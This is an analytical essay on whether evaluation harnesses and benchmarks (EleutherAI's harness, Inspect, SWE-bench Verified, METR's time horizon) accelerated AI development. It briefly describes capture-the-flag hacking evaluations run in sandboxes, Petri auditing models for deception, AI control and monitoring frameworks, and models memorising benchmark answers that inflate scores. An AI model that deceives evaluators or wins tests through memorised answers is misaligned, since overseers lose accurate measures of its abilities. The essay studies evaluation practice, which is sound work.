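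The record supports the first half fairly well. By mid-2021 EleutherAI could already list several well-funded projects of this kind, including PanGu-α and HyperCLOVA. But "just about anyone" was an exaggeration. EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022, more than twenty months after the GPT-3 paper, and it had about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3. It was then the largest language model that anyone could freely download. By the end of the year it was tied for sixth, and the largest was the size of GPT-3. Other groups would probably have released large open models within a year, although EleutherAI members helped with one of the new ones, BLOOM.

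Critics on alignment forums replied that open models help researchers who don't care about safety just as much as they help those who do. Some also pointed out that Leahy had agreed in 2019 not to release a copy of GPT-2, to avoid setting a bad precedent, but was working on an open GPT-3 a year later. EleutherAI's defenders answered that its models were too far behind the frontier to contribute much to dangerous capabilities. That answer applies only to the leading developers, and the critics were also worried about open models helping everyone else.

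The harness attracted much less debate. Biderman and colleagues write in their impact statement that they "do not see strong potential negative societal impacts" and that they expect better benchmarking to make unsafe deployments less likely. They do not discuss whether better benchmarking might also speed up the development of more capable models.

### When the equivalents arrived

Many groups have since released their own harnesses. Some of these harnesses started from EleutherAI's work, so they aren't evidence of what would have happened without it.

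| Harness | Maker | Motive | First public version | Independent of EleutherAI's code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | EleutherAI | Reproducible tests on existing benchmarks | September 2021 (repository from August 2020) | – |
| BIG-bench | Google and outside contributors | Collecting hard new tasks to measure and forecast capabilities | Early 2021 (paper in June 2022) | Yes |
| BigCode's harness | BigCode, an open project | Testing models that write code | August 2022 | No, modelled on it |
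| HELM | Stanford | Comparing many models under the same conditions | November 2022 | Yes |
| OpenAI Evals | OpenAI | Finding weaknesses in OpenAI's models | March 2023 | Yes |
| OpenCompass | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Comparing models in Chinese and English | July 2023 | Yes |
| lighteval | Hugging Face | Testing models during its own training work | February 2024 | No, began as an extension |
| Harbor | The makers of Terminal-Bench | Running agents in isolated environments, for testing and training | November 2025 | Yes |

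HELM is the first independent entry that does roughly the same job. It came 14 months after the harness's first numbered release and about 27 months after the repository appeared. The shorter gap is probably the better estimate, because Biderman and colleagues say they built the harness in 2021. If BIG-bench counts as an equivalent, the numbered release had no lead. But BIG-bench's main purpose was to gather new tasks, and a developer who wanted to run the established benchmarks still needed another tool. Several people who worked on the harness were also among BIG-bench's hundreds of contributors.

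It therefore seems reasonable to estimate EleutherAI's lead on a general-purpose public harness at about a year, though its example may have delayed HELM or sped it up. That lead is irrelevant to harnesses that test agents, because EleutherAI's tool did something different.

Each harness is harder to replace than you would expect from the number of rivals. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 harnesses, including the UK government's Inspect. Some are for computer vision or for training agents by trial and error, and only 13 report how uncertain their scores are, as EleutherAI's does. *Redefining Evaluation Standards* (2025) compares several language-model harnesses. It lists EleutherAI's as focusing mainly on academic benchmarks, OpenAI Evals on OpenAI's own models, and DeepEval on checks for broken features. A start-up checking its chatbot before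 each update might prefer DeepEval, but someone comparing base models would find it a poor substitute for EleutherAI's harness.

Much of a harness's value also comes from what people have connected to it. Zhao and colleagues sorted 16,560 user-reported problems and requests and found that 41% concerned loading models, datasets and scoring programs. The most common cause was a missing feature. Developers can copy a harness's basic design in weeks, but their version may still lack hundreds of the original's tasks.

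Even two harnesses with the same tasks may not be interchangeable, as the LLaMA scores showed. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* makes the same point about GPQA-Diamond, a science test that is simple to run but still requires whoever writes the code to choose the prompt and the sampling settings. A developer who wants to compare a model with earlier results needs the harness that produced them. This gives the most popular harness an advantage over its rivals today, but the field would not necessarily have been worse off without it. If EleutherAI had never released a harness, the field might have settled on HELM, and developers would have had the same benefit from sharing a standard.

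### Leaders and followers

OpenAI tested GPT-3 on dozens of benchmarks for its May 2020 paper, three months before EleutherAI's repository existed. OpenAI must already have had evaluation software, so a public harness did not give it that ability any sooner. EleutherAI copied many of the choices described in the paper.

Other leading labs seem to have relied on their own code too. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticises model creators for not using open-source evaluation frameworks for the scores they published. In one case, Google reported 71.8% on MMLU for a Gemini model, but outside researchers got 65.2%. The labs may still have used public harnesses internally, but EleutherAI's documentation names six organisations as users of its harness, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are not among them.

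Developers with less money had more to gain. A group without an evaluation team would have had to piece together code from many papers, then wonder whether a bad score came from the model or the code. The size of the difference is guesswork, but the formula L × a × g × u × e gives a rough idea. Suppose the harness had a lead of 14 months, or 425 days, and testing took up 5% of research everywhere. Suppose also that perhaps 5% of the testing effort at frontier labs used the harness, with a net gain of 5%, and that half of the effort among open-weight developers used it, with a net gain of 50%. With e at 0.5, the harness would have moved the frontier forward by 0.027 days, or 38 minutes, and open-weight developers forward by 2.7 days.

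The second figure can't be added to the first because it measures progress towards models that the leaders already had, which means a slightly smaller gap between open models and the frontier. One estimate of what would have happened if OpenAI had published its GPT-3 training code shows the same pattern. EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX-20B about two months sooner, while Meta would have saved only about two weeks on its far larger OPT-175B because its engineers were more numerous and more experienced.

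Whether helping followers is harmful depends on what they do with the help. They might put more pressure on the leaders, or somebody might misuse a capable model, but the help also lets academics study models without a company's permission. EleutherAI wanted this last effect from the beginning. It can fairly say that the leading labs would have had a harness anyway, but its case for having helped academics and small developers, as it set out to do, depends on the claim that they would not have had one.

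## Inspect: a government institute's harness used by labs

EleutherAI designed its harness mainly for questions with short answers. Testing whether a model can break into a server is harder, because the model has to take many steps on a computer without damaging anything outside the test. In May 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, released Inspect, a free harness that can run such tests. The institute's technical team had only just passed 30 researchers, according to its *Fourth progress report*. The institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

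JJ Allaire, the founder of the software company RStudio, developed Inspect during a sabbatical at the institute. Allaire (2024), in *Case Study*, describes its purpose as helping researchers, safety organisations, governments and frontier labs to work together, so labs were among the intended users from the start. The institute chose the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. Interoperable Europe's *Inspect, the UK government backed open source AI testing platform* (2024) quotes the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, calling the release "our effort to contribute back" to open-source developers. It also wrongly calls Inspect the first open-source tool for evaluating AI. EleutherAI's harness is more than two and a half years older.

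### One evaluation from start to score

An evaluation in Inspect has three parts. The dataset is a list of problems, each with a target, which is either the correct answer or grading instructions. The solver produces an answer and can be anything from a single model call to a complete agent. The scorer compares the answer with the target, either by matching text or by using a language model as a judge.

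The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* guide includes a "capture the flag" test, a hacking exercise in which the player searches a computer for a hidden string of text, the flag. Inspect reads a challenge from the dataset, along with its files and the correct flag. It then starts a sandbox and copies the files into it. The sandbox is an isolated environment where the agent can run commands without affecting the host machine.

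The solver here is a ReAct agent, the simple loop that METR also uses. Inspect sends the model the instructions and descriptions of two tools, one for running shell commands and one for running Python. The model might first use the shell tool to list the files. Inspect runs the command in the sandbox and returns the output. If one of the files is an encrypted message, the model might write a short program to decode it, read the result and submit what looks like a flag. It has up to three attempts. A limit of 30 messages stops an agent that is making no progress.

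The scorer then checks whether the correct flag appears in the submitted answer. Inspect does the same for every challenge, calculates the overall score and saves a log of each message, command and result. A researcher who opens the log can see whether the agent lacked the skill or the test was broken. Apart from the code that loads the challenges, the evaluation takes about two dozen lines.

For larger evaluations, Inspect can run many problems in parallel, retry after a network failure without repeating finished work, and pause for a person to approve a risky action. It can also replace the ReAct agent with Claude Code or Codex. It intercepts third-party agents' calls to a model, redirects them to the model under test and records the exchange.

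Like other harnesses, Inspect works just as well for ordinary tasks. Inspect Evals, a companion collection of ready-made tests, includes software bugs from SWE-bench as well as hacking challenges. The collection had dozens of tests when it opened in November 2024 and now has more than 200. Arcadia Impact, which managed the collection in 2025, listed developing agent scaffolds as one of the collection's uses.

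Allaire has tried to keep Inspect's agent tools for testing. In a talk described in *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (Husain, 2025), he said that Inspect had almost all the same tools as LangChain, a popular kit for building agents, but that he did not want to steer people towards uses other than testing. He then relented a little over the web browser. The licence lets users choose how to use the tools anyway.

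### Why Apollo and METR gave up their own harnesses

METR had built a harness called Vivaria for its own use in 2023. METR's *Comparison with Inspect* (2024), last updated that August, shows how much Vivaria and Inspect overlapped. Both ran agents with tools on a set of tasks, had a web browser view of what the agents had done, and could let a person attempt a task with the agent's tools. Vivaria ran on a central server, while Inspect ran from the command line and saved logs that users could send to anyone.

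Unlike Inspect, Vivaria let a researcher return to an earlier point in a run, change the agent's settings and continue from there. Inspect handled simple question-and-answer tests, which Vivaria was not designed for. METR listed human approval of actions and limits on token use as advantages of Vivaria, but noted that Inspect would soon have both. Two safety groups were therefore writing the same features within months of each other.

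Apollo Research had a third harness, on which it had run tens of thousands of test samples over about a year. It replaced this with Inspect after a three-month trial. According to *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, the company hesitated because it would have less control over the design, would wait longer for features it wanted, and might need weeks to convert its existing tests. But it had found it "quite painful" to rewrite its tests for partners who used other software, and it was impressed that the Inspect team often answered complex questions within hours.

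The institute later reported that Apollo had switched because of "features which would take us months to build ourselves". This overstates the evidence, because Apollo's original sentence was about features it expected Inspect to add, such as secure sandboxes for agents and tools for examining a model's internal workings. Inspect already had some features that Apollo's harness lacked, including web browsing, but Apollo did not necessarily need them all yet. "Months" was a forecast of the work Apollo would avoid, and nobody measured the time it saved.

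METR's move produced better data. METR ran five models on the same tasks in both harnesses for *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026.

| Model | Time horizon in Vivaria | Time horizon in Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

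GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on tasks in Vivaria than in Inspect, which METR attributes to differences in the scaffold and prompts. The other three models showed no significant difference. On METR's new task suite, each of three models had almost the same time horizon in both harnesses. Moving to Inspect evidently did not make agents more capable, so any benefit to METR must have come from saving staff time or making larger tests practical.

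METR now recommends Inspect for new projects and has written Hawk, a platform for running it on cloud computers. In 2024 it had suggested that it might turn Vivaria into something similar. Apollo promised to contribute improvements to Inspect. The groups could put the effort they had spent on separate harnesses into shared software, although some duplication now occurs among Inspect's extensions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Extensions* lists eight add-ons for different kinds of sandbox. It also lists two frameworks for running experiments on AI control and monitoring, one from the institute and one from Redwood Research, with identical one-line descriptions.

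### How long a lead did Inspect have?

Within the safety field, Inspect had a short lead at most. METR's harness, Vivaria, was working before Inspect came out and had public documentation by August 2024, three months after Inspect's release. If the institute had released nothing, other safety groups could probably have adopted Vivaria, though it would have been somewhat inconvenient for those who wanted to run simple benchmarks.

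This does not settle whether the safety field as a whole gave developers an agent harness earlier than they would otherwise have had one. If Vivaria had taken Inspect's place, companies would still have received a free harness from a safety group. The more relevant comparison is with the agent harness Harbor, which came out in November 2025, 18 months after Inspect.

Eighteen months is probably an overestimate. Harbor's developers might have started sooner if no other harness had existed, and several agent benchmarks already came with code for running their own tasks. But this code was a poor substitute for a shared harness. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire calls agent benchmarks time-consuming and complex to set up, and Arcadia describes the alternative to its collection as unmaintained research code scattered across individual projects. A developer could have run one such benchmark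 in early 2024, but would have had to repeat much of the work to run another.

### What is known about labs' use

Husain's account of the June 2025 talk lists Anthropic, DeepMind and Grok among the labs that had adopted Inspect as their framework of choice. The list is weak evidence by itself because it comes second-hand from an event with the tool's creator, includes no details of how the labs used Inspect, and has Grok, a chatbot, in place of xAI, the company that makes it. Allaire had also said that frontier labs were among the organisations that contributed code in 2024, but did not name them.

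xAI has since confirmed its part. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company reports that it used Inspect to run CyBench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, and that the model solved 43% of them without guidance. This is direct evidence of use, though only for one test of a dangerous capability. For a later model, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes an audit with an internal tool that the company had built from Petri 2.0.

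Petri, Anthropic's open-source program for finding worrying behaviour in models, is based on Inspect, according to The Decoder. One model acts as an auditor and puts the model under test through invented situations, while another reads the transcripts and scores them for problems such as deception. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The evidence for Anthropic is therefore also strong, but it concerns a program built on Inspect and, again, safety testing.

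The evidence that Google DeepMind uses Inspect is much weaker. Inspect Evals includes a version of the company's capture-the-flag tests, but outsiders can add published tests to the collection, so this doesn't show that DeepMind itself runs them on Inspect.

Safety testing can also help a product, since customers dislike a model that lies to them or agrees with everything they say. But such testing is very different from using Inspect to decide how to train the next model. The best evidence for that second use comes from companies that supply training software.

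Thinking Machines Lab sells access to Tinker, a service for retraining language models. In its *Tutorial 204*, a developer attaches tests to a training run, and the software repeats them at a set interval of steps and records the scores. Any Inspect task can serve as one of these tests. If a model's programming score stops rising, for example, the developer can end the run early or change the data. The lab's *Evaluations* also provides a script for testing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training.

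Hugging Face has connected Inspect to OpenEnv, its software for reinforcement learning environments. After a model trains in one of these environments, Inspect tests it on examples held back from training. Hugging Face's *Evaluating agents with Inspect AI* recommends testing before training as well as after, because a score of 60% means little to someone who doesn't know that the model started at 4%. Developers can use the environment's reward as the Inspect score.

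These integrations show that two companies expected developers to want Inspect for improving models, but not how many developers use it. Both companies also allow alternatives. Thinking Machines lets its customers write their own tests without Inspect, and its sample script includes MMLU, a test that EleutherAI's harness offered well before Inspect existed. The net gain from Inspect must be tiny for that test, but it could be much larger for an agent test that needs a sandbox.

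According to Hugging Face's *lighteval 0.13.0*, Inspect is now the preferred way to run lighteval, the harness that the company began as an extension of EleutherAI's, although not all the tasks have been converted yet. Hugging Face had years of experience in testing models and plenty of other software to choose from, and it made the same choice as METR and Apollo.

### What Inspect saves a frontier lab

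A frontier lab without Inspect would most likely have extended its own code. Labs were testing agents before May 2024, and METR assumed at the time that the labs' agents were better than its own. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) names Harbor, a harness called ARE, and custom-built containers as other options. Developers can also combine harnesses. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used OpenCompass as its main platform and Inspect only for tests of agents.

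None of the labs has published how much time Inspect saved, so the inputs to the formula L × a × g × u × e are guesses. The low case below assumes that Vivaria would have filled the gap after three months and that labs use Inspect almost entirely for safety tests. The high case assumes that the gap would have lasted the full 18 months until Harbor and that labs doing 30% of frontier research use Inspect to guide training.

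| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, lead time | 90 days | 270 days | 550 days |
| a, share of research touched | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| g, net gain | 2% | 5% | 15% |
| u, adoption | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| e, labour into progress | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Time gained | 16 seconds | 49 minutes | 1.2 days |

The true range is probably narrower, because all five guesses are unlikely to be too high or too low together. Adoption is the factor that new evidence could change most. If every frontier lab turned out to rely on Inspect during training, the high estimate would rise to about four days.

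The table leaves out the engineers whom Inspect frees for other work. If Inspect saved a lab with 1,000 technical staff one engineer's time for a year, the lab would gain 0.18 days of progress with e at 0.5. If labs doing a tenth of frontier research save this much, the frontier moves forward by another 26 minutes, bringing the middle estimate to about an hour and a quarter. A lab that already had a harness in 2024 would save only some of the maintenance and would have to spend time converting its tests, as Apollo did.

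The saving could matter more to a small company. If a start-up with ten engineers avoided a year of one engineer's work, it would save over a month of the whole team's time. As with EleutherAI's harness, this would mainly help followers catch up.

### Would anyone else have built it openly?

The estimates for frontier labs are low because those labs could have written a harness privately. But economists have a standard reason to doubt that somebody else would have published one. A shared harness is close to a public good, because nobody has to pay for it and one organisation's use doesn't leave less for others. Companies tend to supply too little of such goods because each counts only its own benefit.

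Suppose a harness costs £2 million to write and maintain, and is worth £200,000 to each of 30 organisations. Together they would gain £6 million, but none would pay the £2 million alone. A frontier lab might value the harness at £5 million and build it anyway, but it would have little financial reason to publish the code, answer strangers' questions or support its competitors' models. The lab would therefore have a harness even without a government institute, while the 30 smaller organisations would depend on someone else to share one for free.

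The finances of Inspect Evals fit this account. In September 2025 the collection had more than 90 tests, and its users included the institute, its US counterpart CAISI, METR and the research organisation RAND. Arcadia had asked the institute to raise its funding from 1.5 full-time posts to 3, but got enough for 1.2 because of budget limits and a new tax requirement. Arcadia estimated that answering users and contributors on time took at least 68 hours of engineering work, and expected to have fewer than 45.

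Arcadia asked for $50,000 on Manifund, a site where donors fund small projects. Marius Hobbhahn, whose group Apollo had adopted Inspect, gave $10,000 from a budget he had been given to distribute. He thought the collection was valuable enough for a large funder to give hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, gave the last $20,000 and agreed that a larger funder should take over. An engineer at a frontier lab earns more than $50,000 a year, so the difficulty was almost certainly not that funders lacked the money.

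Volunteers did not remove the need for paid staff either. Somebody has to review their code, and faulty tests can do harm. Users told Arcadia that some tests crashed and others failed silently, so they had to check the software themselves before relying on a result. Generality Labs, the nonprofit that now maintains the collection, says in *inspect-evals 0.30.0* that it accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance.

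However, companies and large laboratories do sometimes pay for public goods. OpenAI, Hugging Face and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have all released harnesses. They may want to make their preferred tests the standard, or to have outside developers find faults in their models. Anthropic released Petri and then handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit founded by Allaire that also helps develop Inspect.

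However, Anthropic's reason for donating Petri suggests that a lab's harness is not a full equivalent. It wanted Petri to be independent of any lab so that people across the industry would regard the results as neutral. A government that tests a company's models with that company's own software will have trouble getting people to trust the results, even if the software works perfectly. An institute or a nonprofit can solve this problem, which a competing lab can't do even with more funding.

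A lab does not need a neutral tool to check whether a training run improved its own model. Inspect's benefits for outside testing are therefore harder to replace than its benefits for frontier development, which is a reasonable argument in the institute's favour. The argument applies less well to small developers, because they also depend on free software and some of them will use it to make models more capable.

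### The Engineering Playbook

A harness needs a lot of other infrastructure once the tests become large or dangerous. In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a guide to its own infrastructure, with code for some of the parts. *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* divides the system into five layers. "Evaluate" is Inspect itself, and "Isolate" covers sandboxes of different strengths for tests of different risk. "Connect" manages calls to model providers, so that an organisation can control its costs and keep records. "Run" gives researchers a machine, data and computing power, and "Scale" uses supercomputers to host the largest open-weight models.

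The institute says that much of this work is rarely documented, and that every team attempting serious evaluation develops it from scratch. If that is right, many organisations have the motive and skill to build such systems but don't publish them. The Playbook's lead time is then close to zero for a team that has already finished its own version, but could be years for a team that was waiting for someone to publish one.

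Frontier labs belong almost entirely to the first group. They already have the large computing clusters and software they need to train and sell their models, so "Run" and "Scale" offer them little. Those layers are more useful to a university, a new government institute or a start-up that wants to work with a large open model. "Isolate" may be the exception, because a lab can have excellent training infrastructure and still be careless about containing the agents it tests. Copying the institute's methods there would mainly make the lab's tests safer.

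## Task suites that became targets: METR's time horizon and SWE-bench Verified

A harness runs whatever tasks people give it. The tasks can influence AI development in a way that the harness cannot, because they give developers something to aim for. Companies compare their models with competitors' on well-known task suites, and a lab that trails on one has a reason to put more people on the skill it tests. Investors see the same scores and may put more money into AI if progress looks fast.

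A task suite with automatic scoring can also serve as training material, because evaluators build the task, environment and scoring program that reinforcement learning needs. A competent team could often rewrite a suite's code in weeks, but that is weak evidence about either effect, since other developers might never adopt the copy as their standard.

### From a bug report to a training environment

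SymPy is a Python library that does algebra. A user reported that its function kernS crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1) because the code read a variable before giving it a value. SymPy's developers fixed the bug and added a test that checks whether the function returns the right expression.

SWE-bench, which academic researchers released in 2023, turns such records into tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the agent gets the user's report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. An agent working on the kernS bug might find the function, run the failing expression, read the error and edit the file. The harness then runs the developers' new test for (2*x)/(x-1), along with older tests that check whether the agent has broken something else, and the agent solves the task only if every test passes.

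A developer can use the same result for training. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at the kernS bug and four pass. If a pass gets a reward of 1 and a failure gets 0, the average reward is 0.25. A simple version of the GRPO training method scores each attempt by its difference from that average, so each pass scores 0.75 and each failure scores -0.25. Training then makes the steps in the four passing attempts more likely and the steps in the other twelve less likely. One bug changes the model very little, but over thousands of bugs the model can pick up habits that generally lead to working code, such as reproducing an error before trying to fix it.

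If all 16 attempts pass, or all 16 fail, every attempt's score equals the average and the model learns nothing. The best training tasks are therefore those the model solves some of the time. Evaluators aim for slightly harder tasks. METR says it mostly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but may be able to do in one or two years, by which time many of those tasks would be at a useful difficulty for training.

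Training on the published tasks would spoil the test, but developers can collect bug reports, fixes and tests from other projects in the same way and train on those. Academics have done this openly. SWE-Gym (2024) is a collection of such tasks for training agents, and SWE-smith (2025), from a group that includes some of SWE-bench's creators, produces them in large numbers. Frontier labs reveal much less about their training data. METR assumes that they train extensively on automatically checked tasks, and observes that "anything automatically gradable can be an RL environment".

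METR also concludes from this that a test would overestimate models' usefulness at least somewhat unless it were more realistic than the labs' own training environments, which METR considers hard to achieve. If the labs are that good at building environments, they would gain little from training on METR's tasks, many of which are private anyway.

### How SWE-bench Verified came about

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's policy for tracking whether its models are becoming dangerous. One of its categories is autonomy, and in 2024 the ability to complete software engineering tasks without help was a key part of that category's "medium" risk level. OpenAI's Preparedness team wanted to use SWE-bench to measure this ability, but found that some of its tasks were nearly impossible, which made models look less capable than they were.

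In one of these tasks, a user of the library scikit-learn had reported that a function ignored a setting called "copy". The hidden test required the function to issue a warning in the exact words that the library's developers agreed on in a later discussion. The agent could not see this discussion, and the user had not asked for a warning in the bug report.

OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the tasks. Three people reviewed each task, and one serious objection was enough to remove it. The review removed 68.3% of the tasks, mostly because the description was too vague or the tests could reject a correct solution. OpenAI then chose 500 of the remaining tasks and released them with the SWE-bench team in August 2024. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them with the best open-source scaffold OpenAI tried, compared with 16% on the original benchmark. Scores also rose among tasks of similar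 difficulty, so easier tasks alone did not explain the increase.

A safety team made SWE-bench Verified to test autonomy more accurately, which also made it a more accurate test of coding products. Its scores became one of the main numbers that companies used to advertise their models. In October 2024 Anthropic announced an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reported that its score on the benchmark had risen from 33.4% to 49.0%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark "a standard metric reported in frontier model releases".

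### Why OpenAI stopped using it

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other companies to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. At least six experienced engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82, which is 16% of the whole suite. Some tests called a function by a name the task description never mentioned. Others checked for fixes to several bugs when the description covered only one.

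Some of the answers were also in the models' training data, since the tasks come from public code. One task for Django, a kit for building websites, required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced another task's description and fix from its ID number alone. All the frontier models OpenAI tested could reproduce specific details of at least some tasks.

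This shows that the models had trained on some of the answers, but not that developers had used the tasks for reinforcement learning. The fixes were in popular open-source projects, so they would have ended up in training data even if nobody had created the benchmark. Practising on thousands of bugs may make a model a better programmer, but remembering the fix for a particular bug raises its score without improving its skill. To the extent that companies' scores came from memory, SWE-bench Verified exaggerated progress.

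OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It later audited that benchmark too and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. In the audit, OpenAI warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety and affect research priorities. The warning about research priorities is good evidence that benchmarks act as targets, because it comes from a company that sets such priorities.

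### Would another benchmark have done the same job?

Developers were already competing on SWE-bench before OpenAI's Preparedness team cleaned it up. By early August 2024, the top agents had solved 20% of the original tasks and 43% of an easier subset called SWE-bench Lite. The academic team also developed the method of turning bug reports into tasks, which makes it possible to build training environments in bulk.

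Others were also close to doing that. OpenAI says it diagnosed the faults at the same time as the work behind Agentless, the academic scaffold that got the best results with GPT-4o. It also credits Tao Lin with pointing out many of the problems first. METR's time horizon paper lists a Tao Lin as an author, so some of the credit may belong to a second safety group. In that case, OpenAI's team was easier to replace than the safety community as a whole.

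The cleaning would have been cheap for any frontier lab. Reviewing each of the 1,699 tasks three times takes 5,097 reviews. At half an hour per review and $100 an hour, that would cost about $255,000. But a lab that paid for this might have kept the result private, and companies would then have continued to use SWE-bench Lite in their announcements.

A rough calculation with the formula L × a × g × u × e gives a small speedup. Suppose SWE-bench Verified had a lead of 180 days, 10% of frontier research was about coding agents, a cleaner test made this research 5% more productive, and labs doing 80% of frontier research used the test. With e at 0.5, the speedup would be 0.36 days, or about nine hours.

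The calculation leaves out any shift of effort towards fixing bugs and away from other skills. But customers were eager to pay for coding assistants, so most of that shift would probably have happened without the benchmark. An equivalent benchmark would very likely have had almost the same influence within a few months.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is measured in human working time, so one chart can cover many years of progress. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170 tasks. For example, a person needs three seconds to say which of four files is a shell script, nine minutes to fix the input files for a molecular simulation, 56 minutes to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and eight hours to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

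To get these times, METR had skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. METR ignored the failed attempts and took the geometric mean of the times for the successful ones. If one person needed an hour and another needed four, the task counts as two hours long (the square root of 1 × 4), so a single slow person has less influence than in an ordinary average. For 21 tasks without human attempts, METR's researchers estimated the time.

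METR then fits this curve to each agent's results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's predicted chance of success and t is the time a human needs. σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and equals 0.5 at zero. METR fits h and β to the data. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is 50%, so h is the time horizon. β describes how steeply the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

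For example, an agent with a two-hour time horizon and a β of 0.6 (with base-2 logarithms) has a predicted success rate of 65% on a one-hour task and 35% on a four-hour task. The rate reaches 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes, a fifth of the time horizon. METR found a similar ratio in its real data, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. The best models' time horizon doubled about every 207 days, or seven months. METR often has to explain that a time horizon is not how long an agent can work alone, since agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. These figures apply mainly to software tasks. Using the same method, METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen.

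### Where the measurement stands

METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026. Measured on these tasks, the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since the start of 2024. People had completed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR used estimated times for the rest. Soon afterwards the suite became too easy for the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

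Results at this level are sensitive to small decisions. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, some recent models lost up to 20% of their time horizon, while older models changed less. The growth rate is more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10%, although a systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. But equal steps on the chart may not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026) argues in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

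METR published a major update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

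Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a similar gap in real work inside AI companies, using data that OpenAI and Google have published on the tasks their staff give to AI. At 80% success, the task lengths estimated from METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. These estimates are extrapolated from a separate index of benchmark scores rather than measured by METR. They still suggest that anyone who reads the chart as showing how long a job AI can take over will be far too optimistic, and an investor could act on that mistake.

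### The comparison with Moore's law

In 2026 a critic who had written one of METR's tasks argued that the time horizon chart probably increases the risk from AI, because it is more useful to investors and AI companies than to the public. The critic's main example was Sequoia, a leading venture capital firm. In January 2026 Sequoia's Pat Grady and Sonya Huang called the performance of agents on long tasks the "one exponential curve to bet on" and cited METR's measurements. They extended the trend to predict agents that reliably complete a day's work by 2028 and a year's work by 2034. The critic thought the chart had probably brought more money into AI, since other venture capitalists tend to follow leading firms.

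The critic also compared the chart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, later described the law as "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy". Chip companies expected their competitors to keep up with the curve, so they invested enough to move at least as fast. METR's trend could have the same effect on AI companies, even if they never trained on METR's tasks.

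A METR researcher, speaking personally, had already answered a similar worry. The researcher said that AI companies believed in self-improving AI and were openly working towards it before METR published anything, but that the public was largely unaware of this. The researcher argued that the public can learn from the chart what the companies already think, which helps policymakers prepare and companies write safety policies. The researcher accepted that drawing attention to such a measure inevitably adds some hype, but considered the overall effect very positive.

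The researcher also described what they would expect to see if the chart mainly sped up AI. Companies would ask METR how to make their models better agents, business customers would choose models by time horizon, and company roadmaps would include targets such as a 16-hour time horizon by a certain quarter. The researcher had not heard of any of this happening. METR has also tried to limit competition over the measure, for example by not publishing a leaderboard or colouring the models by company.

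These observations are fairly good evidence about the labs, since METR would know if the labs were asking for such advice. They are much weaker evidence about investors, who can look at the chart and invest more without telling METR.

The Moore's law comparison is also weaker than it looks. A new generation of chips needs machines, materials and designs from many companies, all ready at about the same time, so a shared schedule helps each company plan. The METR researcher thought this was probably how Moore's law sped up the chip industry, and that planning around time horizons is much harder. A lab can plan to buy more chips or build more training environments, but it can't know in advance what time horizon the resulting model will have.

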